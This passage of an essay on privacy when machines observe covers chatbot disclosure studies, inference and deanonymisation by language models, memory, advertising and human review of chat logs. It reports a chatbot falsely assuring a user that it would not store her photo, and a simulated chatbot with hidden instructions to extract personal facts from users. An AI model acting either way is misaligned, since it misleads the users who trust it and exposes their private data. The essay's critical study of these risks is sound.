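Some workers saw benefits in the cameras, such as proof of what had happened if a child remembered it differently. They had far fewer privacy conflicts in their own homes, where most of them controlled the devices, though these usually had less advanced features.

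The employers could watch much of the footage themselves, so the interviews don't isolate the effect of the software. One woman had seen her employer slap a colleague who was caught on camera using her phone. When the employer demanded the woman's own phone, she handed it over immediately. She had good reason to fear her employer, and the software made that fear worse by adding to what the employer could find out.

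Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people may get used to tracking over time and stop noticing who or what is doing it. That may be true of a badge or an app, but many of the domestic workers still felt self-conscious. We cannot tell from the interviews how common that feeling is, because He and colleagues chose a small group and had no unmonitored workers for comparison.

### What a feeling of intrusion shows

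The nanny who acts for the camera is harmed even if nobody ever watches the footage, because she can't relax while she works. An employer who causes this ought to have a good reason. Saying that only software is watching is not an adequate answer, because being watched by software is part of what upsets her.

But her discomfort is a poor measure of how much privacy she has lost. The employees under the dummy camera feel watched although no one has learned anything about them, and the perfect voyeur's victim loses privacy without feeling anything. Calo expected such mismatches. *Fantastic New Privacy Article* (Blackman, 2010) quotes his aim of "uncoupling" privacy harm from privacy violations, so that either can occur without the other.

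In the experiments, too, people's sense of privacy did not always match how they were actually monitored. In Schlund and Zitek's third study, students reported a greater invasion of privacy when they thought an AI was monitoring them, although the AI was only a name on a Zoom account. Raveendhran and Fast's participants were more at ease when no person analysed the data, but the badges collected just as much about them. Raveendhran and Fast warn that this ease may lead people to accept intensive tracking without considering that companies often store the data and share it with others.

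Calo suggests designing technology so that people's sense of being observed better matches whether they are. Since few people read privacy policies, a website could show them what looks like a person at the moment it collects their data, so that they feel observed. This might well work better than a policy, but it would deliberately cause some of the discomfort that Calo counts as a harm.

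## Whether people tell chatbots more than they tell people

People under surveillance usually have little say over what the observer records, whereas people talking to a chatbot decide what to type. Many type things they have told nobody else, but studies of self-disclosure (telling another party personal information about oneself) have found that people do not always tell machines more than they tell other people. When they do, they may have reasons other than feeling safe. So although people rarely confide in an observer they find intrusive, their openness with a chatbot does not necessarily show that they find it less intrusive than a person.

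### From ELIZA to virtual interviewers

In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. People confided in ELIZA, but when he suggested recording their conversations so he could examine them, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

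Researchers later compared computer questionnaires with traditional interviews and forms. Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler combined the results statistically in a meta-analysis and found that people disclosed more to the computer. The difference was largest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes this research and quotes Weisband and Kiesler's explanation that computers give people "an illusion of privacy, the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer". It was an illusion because somebody usually read the answers later.

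A survey method that needs no computer suggests that people mainly dislike having someone listen as they answer. An interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope. People are more honest this way than when they answer aloud, even though they know that someone will eventually open the envelope.

Gratch and colleagues tested the same idea with a virtual interviewer, a computer-generated character that asked people about their mental health. They told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled the character, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the character said. In both groups, software ran some of the interviews and a hidden person ran the rest.

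Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. Neither result depended on whether a person or a computer was really in control. According to USC Today, people were also more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing.

The team analysed only 154 of the 239 people it recruited, partly because it left out those who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. The results therefore describe people who believed what the researchers told them. Unlike a doctor or a friend, the human in this experiment was a stranger who watched from another room and spoke through the character. People might well tell a doctor they know more than they would tell either version of the character.

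Four years later, Annabell Ho and colleagues asked whether people benefit as much from confiding in a chatbot. They had 98 people chat online with a partner the researchers described as either a chatbot or a person, but a person always wrote the replies. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that those who thought they had confided in a chatbot gained as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits as those who thought they had confided in a person. Talking about feelings helped people more than talking about facts. Because a person wrote every reply, the study could not show whether a real chatbot of the time would have provided the same benefits.

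### Recent experiments

Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that people disclosed more to a chatbot when they were told it was human. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting.

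*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. A human name and introduction still seem to have been enough to make them write more. But participants expressed stronger emotions to D12, both positive and negative, and rated it slightly friendlier. So they disclosed more to Sam if disclosure means the number of words, but perhaps not if it means the strength of feeling. The study was also very small, and its short conversations covered everyday topics such as work and personal goals, so it is weak evidence about how people share secrets.

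A much larger study, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of labelling a conversation partner as human or AI from the effect of who or what wrote the partner's words. It had 492 German university students exchange answers with a partner they had never met. In the more personal version, the eight questions covered subjects such as a person's most treasured memory. No partner was actually present, and the answers had been written in advance by either students or a Google language model playing fictional students.

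In the comparison of labels, which involved 334 participants, those who thought their partner was an AI wrote less (182 words on average, against 198) and felt less close to it (3.72 against 4.17 on a nine-point scale). But their answers contained the same proportion of words about themselves, their emotions and their relationships, which is how the researchers measured self-disclosure. This measure is crude, because "I love my sister's cooking" could score as highly as "I hide my drinking from my sister".

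When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to that partner when an AI wrote the answers than when real students did. The AI's answers used more personal and emotional words, and participants responded by disclosing slightly more about themselves. The AI made up these personal details for students who did not exist, so people may reveal real facts about their lives in return for fictional ones.

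Other experiments have compared chatbots with each other. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) varied how human-like a chatbot seemed and recorded what 222 people told it, instead of asking what they would be willing to tell it. Human-like features made the chatbot seem socially closer, but could also make it unsettling. People who trusted it did not necessarily disclose more. People who worried about privacy disclosed less, but this tendency was weaker when the information was very sensitive. Perhaps people with a sensitive problem need help badly enough to set their worries aside, or perhaps almost everyone is careful with such information, even those who don't usually worry about privacy.

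*Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) combined 21 quantitative studies to identify what leads people to disclose health information to AI and how they feel as a result. The findings are useful for designing medical chatbots, but they don't show whether the same patients would have told a nurse more.

### What people reveal in real conversations

Records of real conversations show what people bring up by themselves, whereas in most experiments the researchers choose the questions. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and its academic partners used software to sort a large sample of messages by topic and put 1.9% of them under relationships and personal reflection. People were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so that share comes to almost 50 million a day. It leaves out questions about health, which the researchers counted separately.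 Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations that year as emotional, such as requests for support or personal advice.

These percentages describe conversations about personal matters, but people also reveal personal information when they use chatbots for other tasks. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues analysed chats that people had agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Identifying details appeared in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the requests to edit computer code. A letter pasted in for translation may contain names, addresses and news about other people, even though the user is hardly confiding in the chatbot. The chats also included detailed sexual preferences and drug habits, which software would miss if it looked only for names and numbers.

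These users knew that researchers would receive their chats, so some may have held back, and the people who care most about privacy probably never signed up. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of things people reveal than of how often the average user reveals them.

It is also hard to say how many people treat a chatbot as a confidant. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that nearly a third of young men have dated an AI partner and that Character.ai, a service on which people talk to invented characters, has more than 20 million users a month. "Dated" could mean anything from trying one out for an evening to buying rings and holding a wedding, as one woman interviewed for the paper did. Many Character.ai users may be playing a role instead of talking about their own lives.

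### Why the results conflict

Several things affect how much people disclose, and each experiment changed only some of them. Fear of judgement gives people a reason to prefer a machine, but mostly when the topic is embarrassing. This may explain why people were more at ease with a computer when Gratch and colleagues asked about mental health, but wrote more to a supposed human when Warren-Smith and colleagues asked about everyday life.

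Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used companion apps such as Replika, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. One user found it easier to confide in her companion than in her friends because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". But some users worried that revealing something might change how the chatbot responded to them, and some deleted conversations from its memory to shape what it "knew" about them. Elliott and Soifer would call this persona-building if the audience were human, and people apparently do it even for a chatbot that may form no impression of them.

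Gossip is a separate worry from judgement, because a sympathetic friend could still tell someone else. The same Replika user said there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Ma and colleagues heard much the same when they interviewed 17 people with current or former AI romantic partners. One woman, who hated it when people shared screenshots of her chats, said she felt safe with AI.

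The experiments provide little evidence about the fear of gossip, because the human partners were strangers or research assistants who couldn't gossip to anyone the participants knew. Someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot or a neighbour about their drinking has much more to fear from the neighbour. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much more people would tell a chatbot than they would tell someone they know.

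Rapport can lead people to disclose more to either a person or a chatbot. People say more to a listener who seems interested and seems to understand them, which may be why Kleinert and colleagues' participants wrote less to a supposed AI. But chatbots have become good at giving this impression. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all said they shared more when they felt this empathy, and almost all also believed it was only a simulation.

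Most participants thought that a chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them, but still felt that it understood them. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death, and valued how it connected her feelings with things she had told it before. She said she would be less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed robotic. Another participant found it easier to say embarrassing things because the chatbot had no genuine empathy. The interviews show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had perceived empathy in a chatbot.

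A chatbot that remembers its users may build more rapport with them, but it also gives them more to worry about. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) studied this trade-off in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They had 127 people talk to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger who would forget everything, and to the others as a companion who would remember.

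When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (5.9 out of 7, against 5.2). When they had talked about hobbies the day before, their comfort did not differ significantly between the two, and they enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the companion. But people did not write significantly more to either chatbot. People may feel safer without revealing any more, which is another reason to be careful with studies that measure only comfort.

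Finally, people may worry about the company behind the chatbot. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees said, "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns". Several others gave false names, and several withheld photographs or official identity numbers. They had almost no fear that the chatbot itself would betray them, but they expected its maker to keep their words. Confiding in a chatbot therefore protected their social privacy but somewhat reduced their institutional privacy.

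These two kinds of privacy are harder to separate than this suggests. The most common worry among Ma and colleagues' 17 interviewees, mentioned by 11 of them, was that their conversations might be exposed, especially to friends, family or colleagues. A man in his forties or fifties compared such exposure to teenagers' intimate pictures spreading online. A chatbot cannot gossip with someone's neighbours, but a leak from the company could reveal more to them than any friend could, because it would contain the person's exact words.

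### What willing disclosure shows

When people tell chatbots things they would hide from other people, it is reasonable to infer that they feel less intruded on by chatbots, at least on those topics. But how much people disclose does not show how much privacy they keep. On the access account, patients who choose to confide in a doctor still lose privacy to the doctor. On the same account, if a chatbot can reduce privacy at all, the people who tell it the most lose the most privacy to it.

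On Menges's account, people who disclose things willingly could still lose no privacy, but only if they know what they are agreeing to, and there is plenty of evidence that some do not.

In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot promised to forget what participants told it, but the researchers logged every message to fix technical problems and count words. They did not read the messages, and nobody seems to have been harmed. Still, participants felt comfortable partly because they believed a false promise.

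A chatbot can also make such promises without anyone planning it. One woman whom Ma and colleagues interviewed was in a romantic relationship with ChatGPT and wanted to send it a photograph of herself, but worried about privacy. It told her that it would not store the picture, and she sent it, although OpenAI collects uploaded files. A language model generally can't check what its maker stores, so the reassurance was unreliable, but it came from the partner she trusted. Another interviewee's AI partner refused photographs of real people, so what users share can depend heavily on the product.

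Some people make the mistake unprompted. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees thought it was safe to share any text because nobody could trace it back to her, but text can identify its writer even without a name. A few of Cao and colleagues' participants assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their information, though a chatbot's sympathetic tone is no evidence of how its makers handle data.

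Other people disclose because they have given up on privacy. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees said that people could either have privacy or talk to their AI partner, and that she would choose her partner every time. Another said her data was just a drop in the sea. These people knew they were giving up privacy, so their choices are better informed than those of someone who believes a false promise. But someone who thinks companies already have everything may confide in a chatbot because they see no point in holding back, even if they find it no less intrusive than a person.

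A chatbot can also draw people out by asking another question, remembering the last answer and responding warmly at any hour. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* reports mixed results from research on chatbots that talk about themselves. One encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, but another failed to create intimacy. A user of a companion chatbot told Chiu and Foote that it was easy to overshare, "especially by mistake". A few of Cao and colleagues' participants avoided speaking aloud to chatbots because they got too absorbed in the conversation, but most participants in that study took no steps to protect their privacy.

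The companion users who gave false names had thought about which details could hurt them, and some had read the privacy policy before they began. A mistaken belief about storage also matters only if it changed what the person did. So none of this means that people who confide in chatbots are generally fools or victims.

In the experiment with the virtual interviewer, participants became more guarded when they thought a person could hear them. People who confide in a chatbot because they think no human will ever see the conversation might do the same if they knew that companies sometimes have staff or contractors read chats. Studies like this one suggest that people relax because they believe they have no human audience, and whether that belief is true depends on the company. Such studies therefore give little support to the claim that people lose no privacy by confiding in a chatbot.

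### When the alternative is telling nobody

People who are ashamed of a problem may tell no one, not even a friend, if they don't tell a chatbot. Telling the chatbot may mean giving up some privacy they would otherwise have kept, but staying silent can mean missing a diagnosis or a chance to get better. Gratch and colleagues point out that the things patients most want to hide, such as drug use or thoughts of suicide, are often what a doctor most needs to know.

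*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites a study in which employees preferred AI counsellors to human ones for talking about stress and anxiety. This preference makes sense if an employee suspects that a human counsellor might talk to their manager, but it would be a mistake if the employer could read the AI's records.

The clearest example comes from the US military. Soldiers who return from a deployment fill in an official health form that goes into their military record under their name, and many hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress because of the stigma. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, had a virtual interviewer ask returning soldiers about their symptoms. In the first of their two studies, which Open Minds says involved 29 people on active duty, soldiers reported more symptoms to the virtual interviewer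 than on the official form. They also reported more to it than on an anonymous version of the form, which suggests that the interviewer's manner helped as well as the anonymity. In the larger second study, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Those soldiers could admit to symptoms without putting them on their record. If the army had added the interviews to their files, the soldiers would have had the same reason to keep quiet as they had with the official form, even with the same friendly, artificial interviewer.

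## Harm that needs no human reader

Suppose a program had scored the soldiers' answers to the virtual interviewer and removed those with the worst scores from the promotion list. Some soldiers would have lost a promotion because of answers that no person had read. This would damage their security interests, and the damage would be just as serious if the program understood nothing.

Even if no human reads their data, software can harm people by inferring things they never said, storing what they said, making decisions about them or influencing what they do. The table shows how each might happen to the person who wrote the page about drinking.

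| | What goes in | What comes out | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | A question about shaky hands | A label such as "probable alcohol problem" | The writer, or someone with a harmless tremor |
| Retention | The page itself | A summary that shapes replies months later, or a slight change to the next model | The writer, and the sister whom the page mentions |
| Decision | A risk score | A higher premium, a rejected application or a closed account | Everyone with a high score, whether or not they drink |
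| Influence | The page, and whatever the software inferred from it | Advice, an advertisement or a price chosen for this reader | The writer, perhaps at a weak moment |

### Inferring facts from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complained online about an intersection where they always got stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The language model GPT-4 worked out that the person lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

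Staab and colleagues ran the first broad study of such inferences. They gave nine language models the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including income, place of birth and relationship status. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three, at roughly a hundredth of what human readers would cost. But the researchers determined the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so these figures measure how often the models agreed with careful human readers, who could also be wrong.

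In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with known facts. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had a language model play each person discussing their mental health with a chatbot. They told the model to speak briefly and treat personal details as private. Another model then read only the conversation and tried to recover 21 attributes. It recovered 33% to 41% of each profile, and when it offered an answer, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and short conversations were not noticeably safer than long ones. Simulated patients may reveal more or less than real ones, although these disclosed about as much as people in real counselling transcripts.

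Real users are harder to study because researchers need both their chats and accurate information about them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) covers 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories and filled in a survey. The researchers removed messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They rated the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

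Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It mistook half of the women for men, misidentified about half of the Pakistani users, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A man and a woman who ask ChatGPT the same question about code are therefore both likely to be taken for men. On Kerr's theory, only the man then loses privacy, but a company that acts on the guess could harm either of them.

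Photographs can also reveal where people are. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested models on 525 ordinary pictures from around the world, without the location data that cameras attach. The general look of a scene mostly helped the models identify the region, and small local details let them place it more precisely.

### Putting a name to anonymous writing

Elliott and Soifer's view that information from automated systems will usually be anonymous was more plausible in 2022 than it is now. Researchers had long known how to match some anonymous records to people. In the best-known case, they used a handful of preferences to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the version of this task with the fewest clues. The agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.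 In other tests, agents sometimes identified people without being asked.

Language models can identify people from ordinary prose, whereas the Netflix method needs structured data such as ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web access a description of each person. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it offered were right. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to find than people trying to hide. But the agent also seems to have identified nine of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, though the researchers could not be certain of those matches.

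Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would have noticed everything the agent did. But the agent cost much less, between $1 and $4 a person. Few people would have paid an investigator to spend hours finding out who wrote an anonymous post about drinking, but an insurer could afford a few dollars.

Some services try to protect chatbot users by passing on their prompts without their names or internet addresses. Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether a company could still recognise its earlier customers from what they typed (*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, 2026). The company could link at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 people who used coding agents, and for up to 10% of users of a general chatbot. With the same settings, it also mistook 10% of the people it had never dealt with for earlier customers.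 Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without looking anything up. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, one text at a time with no web access and no list of candidates. It identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference, although that information had never been public. It also named the accounts behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its stated confidence helped indicate which answers were right. On recent public texts, answers given with at least 25% confidence were correct 87% of the time.

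Success depended heavily on how much the person had already published. Fable 5.2 named 69% of commenters who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those who had not posted there at all. Someone who has written little online could probably type a page about drinking without the model recognising their style, but a novelist or a prolific forum user would be taking a much greater risk.

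### Whether an inference can violate a right to privacy

A company that infers a drinking problem from a question about shaky hands has learned something the user did not mean to tell it. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs the user.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the Inference Principle, the principle that anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising this reveals that his kidneys do not work. Tom infers this. Smith might have preferred him not to know, but it is hard to see what Tom has done wrong. Mainz thinks the same is true when a computer makes the inference, so if Jones keeps telling his neighbour about his pickup truck, the neighbour may use a program to predict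 from the truck how Jones votes.

Mainz gives two main reasons. The first is that if each step towards a conclusion is unobjectionable, the conclusion should be too, much as Robert Nozick thought a distribution of property is just if it came about through just steps. The second is that most philosophers think merely having a thought or knowing a fact cannot violate anybody's rights.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite view, because they think nobody can give up a right by accident. People who absentmindedly leave their keys in the car have not given the car away. Similarly, in an example that Asgarinia later adapted, Annabel publishes her DNA and so gives up her right over it, but she keeps her right over information about a disorder that a geneticist could find in it.

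One real example is Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote the tweets. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity withdrew the app nine days after launching it.

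Rumbold and Wilson accept the awkward consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy by making the effort, even if he told nobody. Mainz adds that if Jones's neighbour knew he could not help drawing the conclusion, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck.

This objection is much weaker when the observer is a company. People often can't help drawing conclusions, but a company chooses whether to run a classifier over its users' chats. It also goes beyond inference when it saves the label "probable alcohol problem" in a database. Mainz could reply that his principle covers only the inference, and that we should judge the saving and later use separately. That reply is consistent, but it means the principle permits less of what companies do than it first seems to.

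The principle also applies only if the company obtained the original information legitimately. Mainz allows that Tom might have acted illegitimately if he had asked about the dialysis to learn something Smith would not have wanted to reveal. A chatbot could do this too. Staab and colleagues simulated one with hidden instructions to steer the conversation towards harmless-looking questions whose answers would reveal where users lived and other personal facts. Someone who answers such questions has hardly agreed to reveal those facts.

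### Memory and deletion

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot's memory, which holds facts taken from what a user typed, from the inferences the chatbot could draw from those facts. If a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the memory might record that she has a fever, and the chatbot might infer that she feels pressure to work when she is ill. Users can often read and delete the stored facts, but they rarely see the inferences.

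Stored facts go out of date. Suppose the person who wrote about drinking has been sober for two years and asks the chatbot for help applying for a job at a vineyard. If its memory still contains "Drinks most evenings since the divorce", it may produce a tactful warning instead of a good application. A friend would have noticed the recovery. A user who knows about the old entry can delete it, but the chatbot may not show why its advice has become cautious.

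Old text can also help to identify people much later. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set with a year between them. Their method matched about a third of the users to the right person among 10,000 candidates, and 99% of the matches it made were correct. Someone who opens a new account to leave an old confession behind may therefore keep enough of the same habits and interests to link the two accounts.

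Training makes deletion harder still. In *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) points out that legal rights to see, correct or delete personal data depend on somebody being able to find the data. Training on a page slightly adjusts a vast number of values inside the model, none of which contains the page by itself. Ogbogu cites research suggesting that even the best methods for editing models leave recoverable traces of the information they were meant to remove. A company could train a new model without the page, but it is unlikely to do so for one user.

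The model may still be unable to recite the page or recognise its writer. Fable 5.2 almost never identified Reddit users who were completely unfamiliar, so one page from someone who has published nothing else probably makes little difference. But for slightly familiar accounts, its success rate rose from 8% with the least reasoning to 38% with the most. People who have published a great deal have the most to lose. They can delete their posts, but Desai and colleagues note that this does not remove what existing models have learned about how they write.

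### Automated decisions

Macnish's robot, which starts legal action by itself, is an extreme example of an automated decision. In more ordinary cases, banks use software to predict who will fail to repay a loan, insurers use it to predict illness, and some authorities use it to predict which prisoners will reoffend if released. An official may approve the result, but someone who sees only a score has not read the information behind it.

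Stanley (2012), in *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)*, imagined email-monitoring software that alerts other computers, which then make their own judgements about the person. He compared being watched by such a system to being watched by a "dogmatic, knee-jerk and thuggish informant". The other computers could all base their judgements on a mistake by the first program, and none of them would have the original message to check it against.

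Even a fairly accurate program can make many mistakes when it judges a large number of people. An insurer might scan the messages of a million customers, 5% of whom have a drinking problem, with software that correctly classifies 90% of those with the problem and 90% of those without it. The software would flag 45,000 of the 50,000 customers with a drinking problem, but also 95,000 of the 950,000 without one. If the insurer charged everyone flagged a higher premium, about two-thirds of the people paying it would not have the problem.

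The same could happen with hiring or account bans. If an employer's software made the mistakes that Zaman and Garimella found, it could sort applicants by gender or nationality even though none of them had mentioned either. A chatbot company might close a novelist's account because its classifier wrongly flagged murder scenes as a threat. The novelist would lose access to years of notes, and a person might not look at the case until the novelist appealed. Rules that protect users from human readers would not have helped, since the novelist's complaint is that nobody read the scenes properly.

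### Advice and advertising

Software can also affect people by changing what they see. A company that delivers alcohol might pay a chatbot's maker to advertise to people who are likely to order a drink in the evening. The chatbot's software would choose them, and nobody at either company would need to know who they were. The person who wrote about drinking would see a well-timed offer. A clinic could buy the same space, and that person might be grateful for its advertisement.

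Advertising based on conversations already exists. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements personalised to the context of a chat, and Pham and colleagues say that both OpenAI and Meta use conversation data for targeted advertising. Chats also add to what advertisers could already learn. Zaman and Garimella collected chats and Google and YouTube histories donated by 212 Indian participants. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chats were especially revealing about age, education and voting preference.

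Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge 215 inferences that software had drawn from their chats. The users were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They generally accepted the chatbot's maker using the inferences, but were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. This fits Nissenbaum's theory, since only the recipient and purpose of the information have changed. But if the chatbot's maker chooses who sees an ad, the advertiser can benefit from an inference without receiving it. People who object only to advertisers having their information may therefore be less protected than they think.

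Biased advice would be harder to notice than an advertisement. If the chatbot recommends an app for cutting down on drinking, the user cannot easily tell whether it is the best one or its maker paid for the recommendation. A shop's AI assistant could likewise offer a smaller discount to someone who had told it how badly they needed the product. Neither study measured whether such targeting changes what people buy, so they are a poor guide to how much harm it does.

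### What a personal agent can see

Users choose what to type to a chatbot, but a personal agent can learn things they never mention. *The Privacy Challenges of Emerging Personalized AI Services* (MacCarthy, 2025) describes AI companies' plans for assistants that would manage people's email and calendars and buy things for them. MacCarthy quotes the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, which thought agents might be most valuable for tasks involving highly sensitive data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described his ideal model as one that "you put your whole life into". By 2026, agents such as Claude Desktop and OpenClaw were becoming popular. Monteiro and colleagues warn that such agents can act on personal information or share it without asking each time.

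An agent connected to someone's email, calendar and payments may be able to see a letter from a liver clinic, a weekly appointment at a church hall and a series of purchases from a liquor store. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest a drinking problem and an attempt to deal with it. The user hasn't told the agent any of this, and may have only wanted help booking a holiday.

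Giving an agent access to an email account lets it see much more than typing a sentence to it does, although it may not open everything it has permission to open, and users can refuse to connect some accounts. Access also exposes other people. The inbox may contain emails from the user's sister about her own marriage, which she never agreed to let an agent read. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he wants assistants to help users keep up with their friends' lives, which they could hardly do without information about those friends.

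### How people and machines compare as observers

The neighbour might read one diary, but will skim the dull parts and forget most of the rest within a month. A company's software can read millions of diaries and, as Elliott and Soifer point out, does not tire. Stored text also keeps the writer's exact words, including things the writer no longer believes.

Discretion is harder to compare. A kind neighbour may see that the writer is getting better and decide to tell no one, but software that reports every score above 0.8 will report this one too. A language model could weigh the circumstances more carefully, but its maker decides whether it may do so and can change the instructions for every user at once.

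People are worse in other ways. The neighbour may enjoy gossip, bear a grudge over a fence, or bring up the drinking during an argument years later. Software bears no grudges, but people who do can use it. Stanley retells Milan Kundera's story of how the Czech police destroyed a leader of the Prague Spring, the reform movement of 1968. They used a machine to record his conversations with a friend, recognised how much his words would hurt him, and broadcast them on the radio.

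The neighbour also knows the writer. A program may need several clues to work out who wrote an unsigned page, but the neighbour might recognise the handwriting, and already knows which sister the page refers to and where the writer works. Stanley observes that people sometimes tell a stranger in a lift things they would never tell anyone they know, because they will not see the stranger again. If the neighbour talks, the writer could lose a job or a marriage within a week. An insurer's program might slightly raise the premiums of a hundred thousand people, most of whom would never find out why.

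## How people come to read what was told to a machine

A company that stores the page about drinking can let people read it, and a court can order the company to do so. This is downstream human access, in which a person later reads information that at first only a machine took in. Even theorists who think a machine cannot reduce anyone's privacy by itself accept that this kind of access reduces it. The remaining questions are largely factual, such as who reads these records and how often.

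### Checking how well the machine works

Companies pay people to check samples of a machine's work because speech recognition software usually can't detect its own mistakes. In 2019, journalists reported that people were reviewing recordings from three of the best-known voice assistants. Bloomberg reported in April that thousands of workers were transcribing recordings from Amazon's Alexa, some reviewing as many as 1,000 clips in a shift. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings that a contractor had passed on, and found that 153 had begun by accident, without the wake command. A contractor then told *The Guardian* that the people who graded Siri's answers for Apple regularly overheard conversations between doctors and patients, apparent drug deals and couples having sex.

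The accidental recordings are the most troubling, because the people recorded had not chosen to talk even to the machine. Apple suspended its grading that August and later resumed it only for users who agreed. Google began asking permission before it stored audio for review, and Amazon let users opt out of having people listen. But in March 2025 Amazon removed another setting, which had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their recordings off its servers.

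Companies also use people to check chatbots. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors were reading real conversations with Meta's chatbot to rate its replies. They saw names, telephone numbers and selfies, and one estimated that more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week contained personal details. In its Gemini notice that year, Google told users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. It also said it could keep chats that reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Hundreds of OpenAI contractors do comparable work on ChatGPT.

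A quality reviewer is observer (b), the distant employee who has never met the writer. The reviewer usually sees no account name and will probably soon forget the page. The writer loses much less social privacy than if the neighbour had read it, but on the access account it is still a loss, and one the writer may have chosen the chatbot to avoid.

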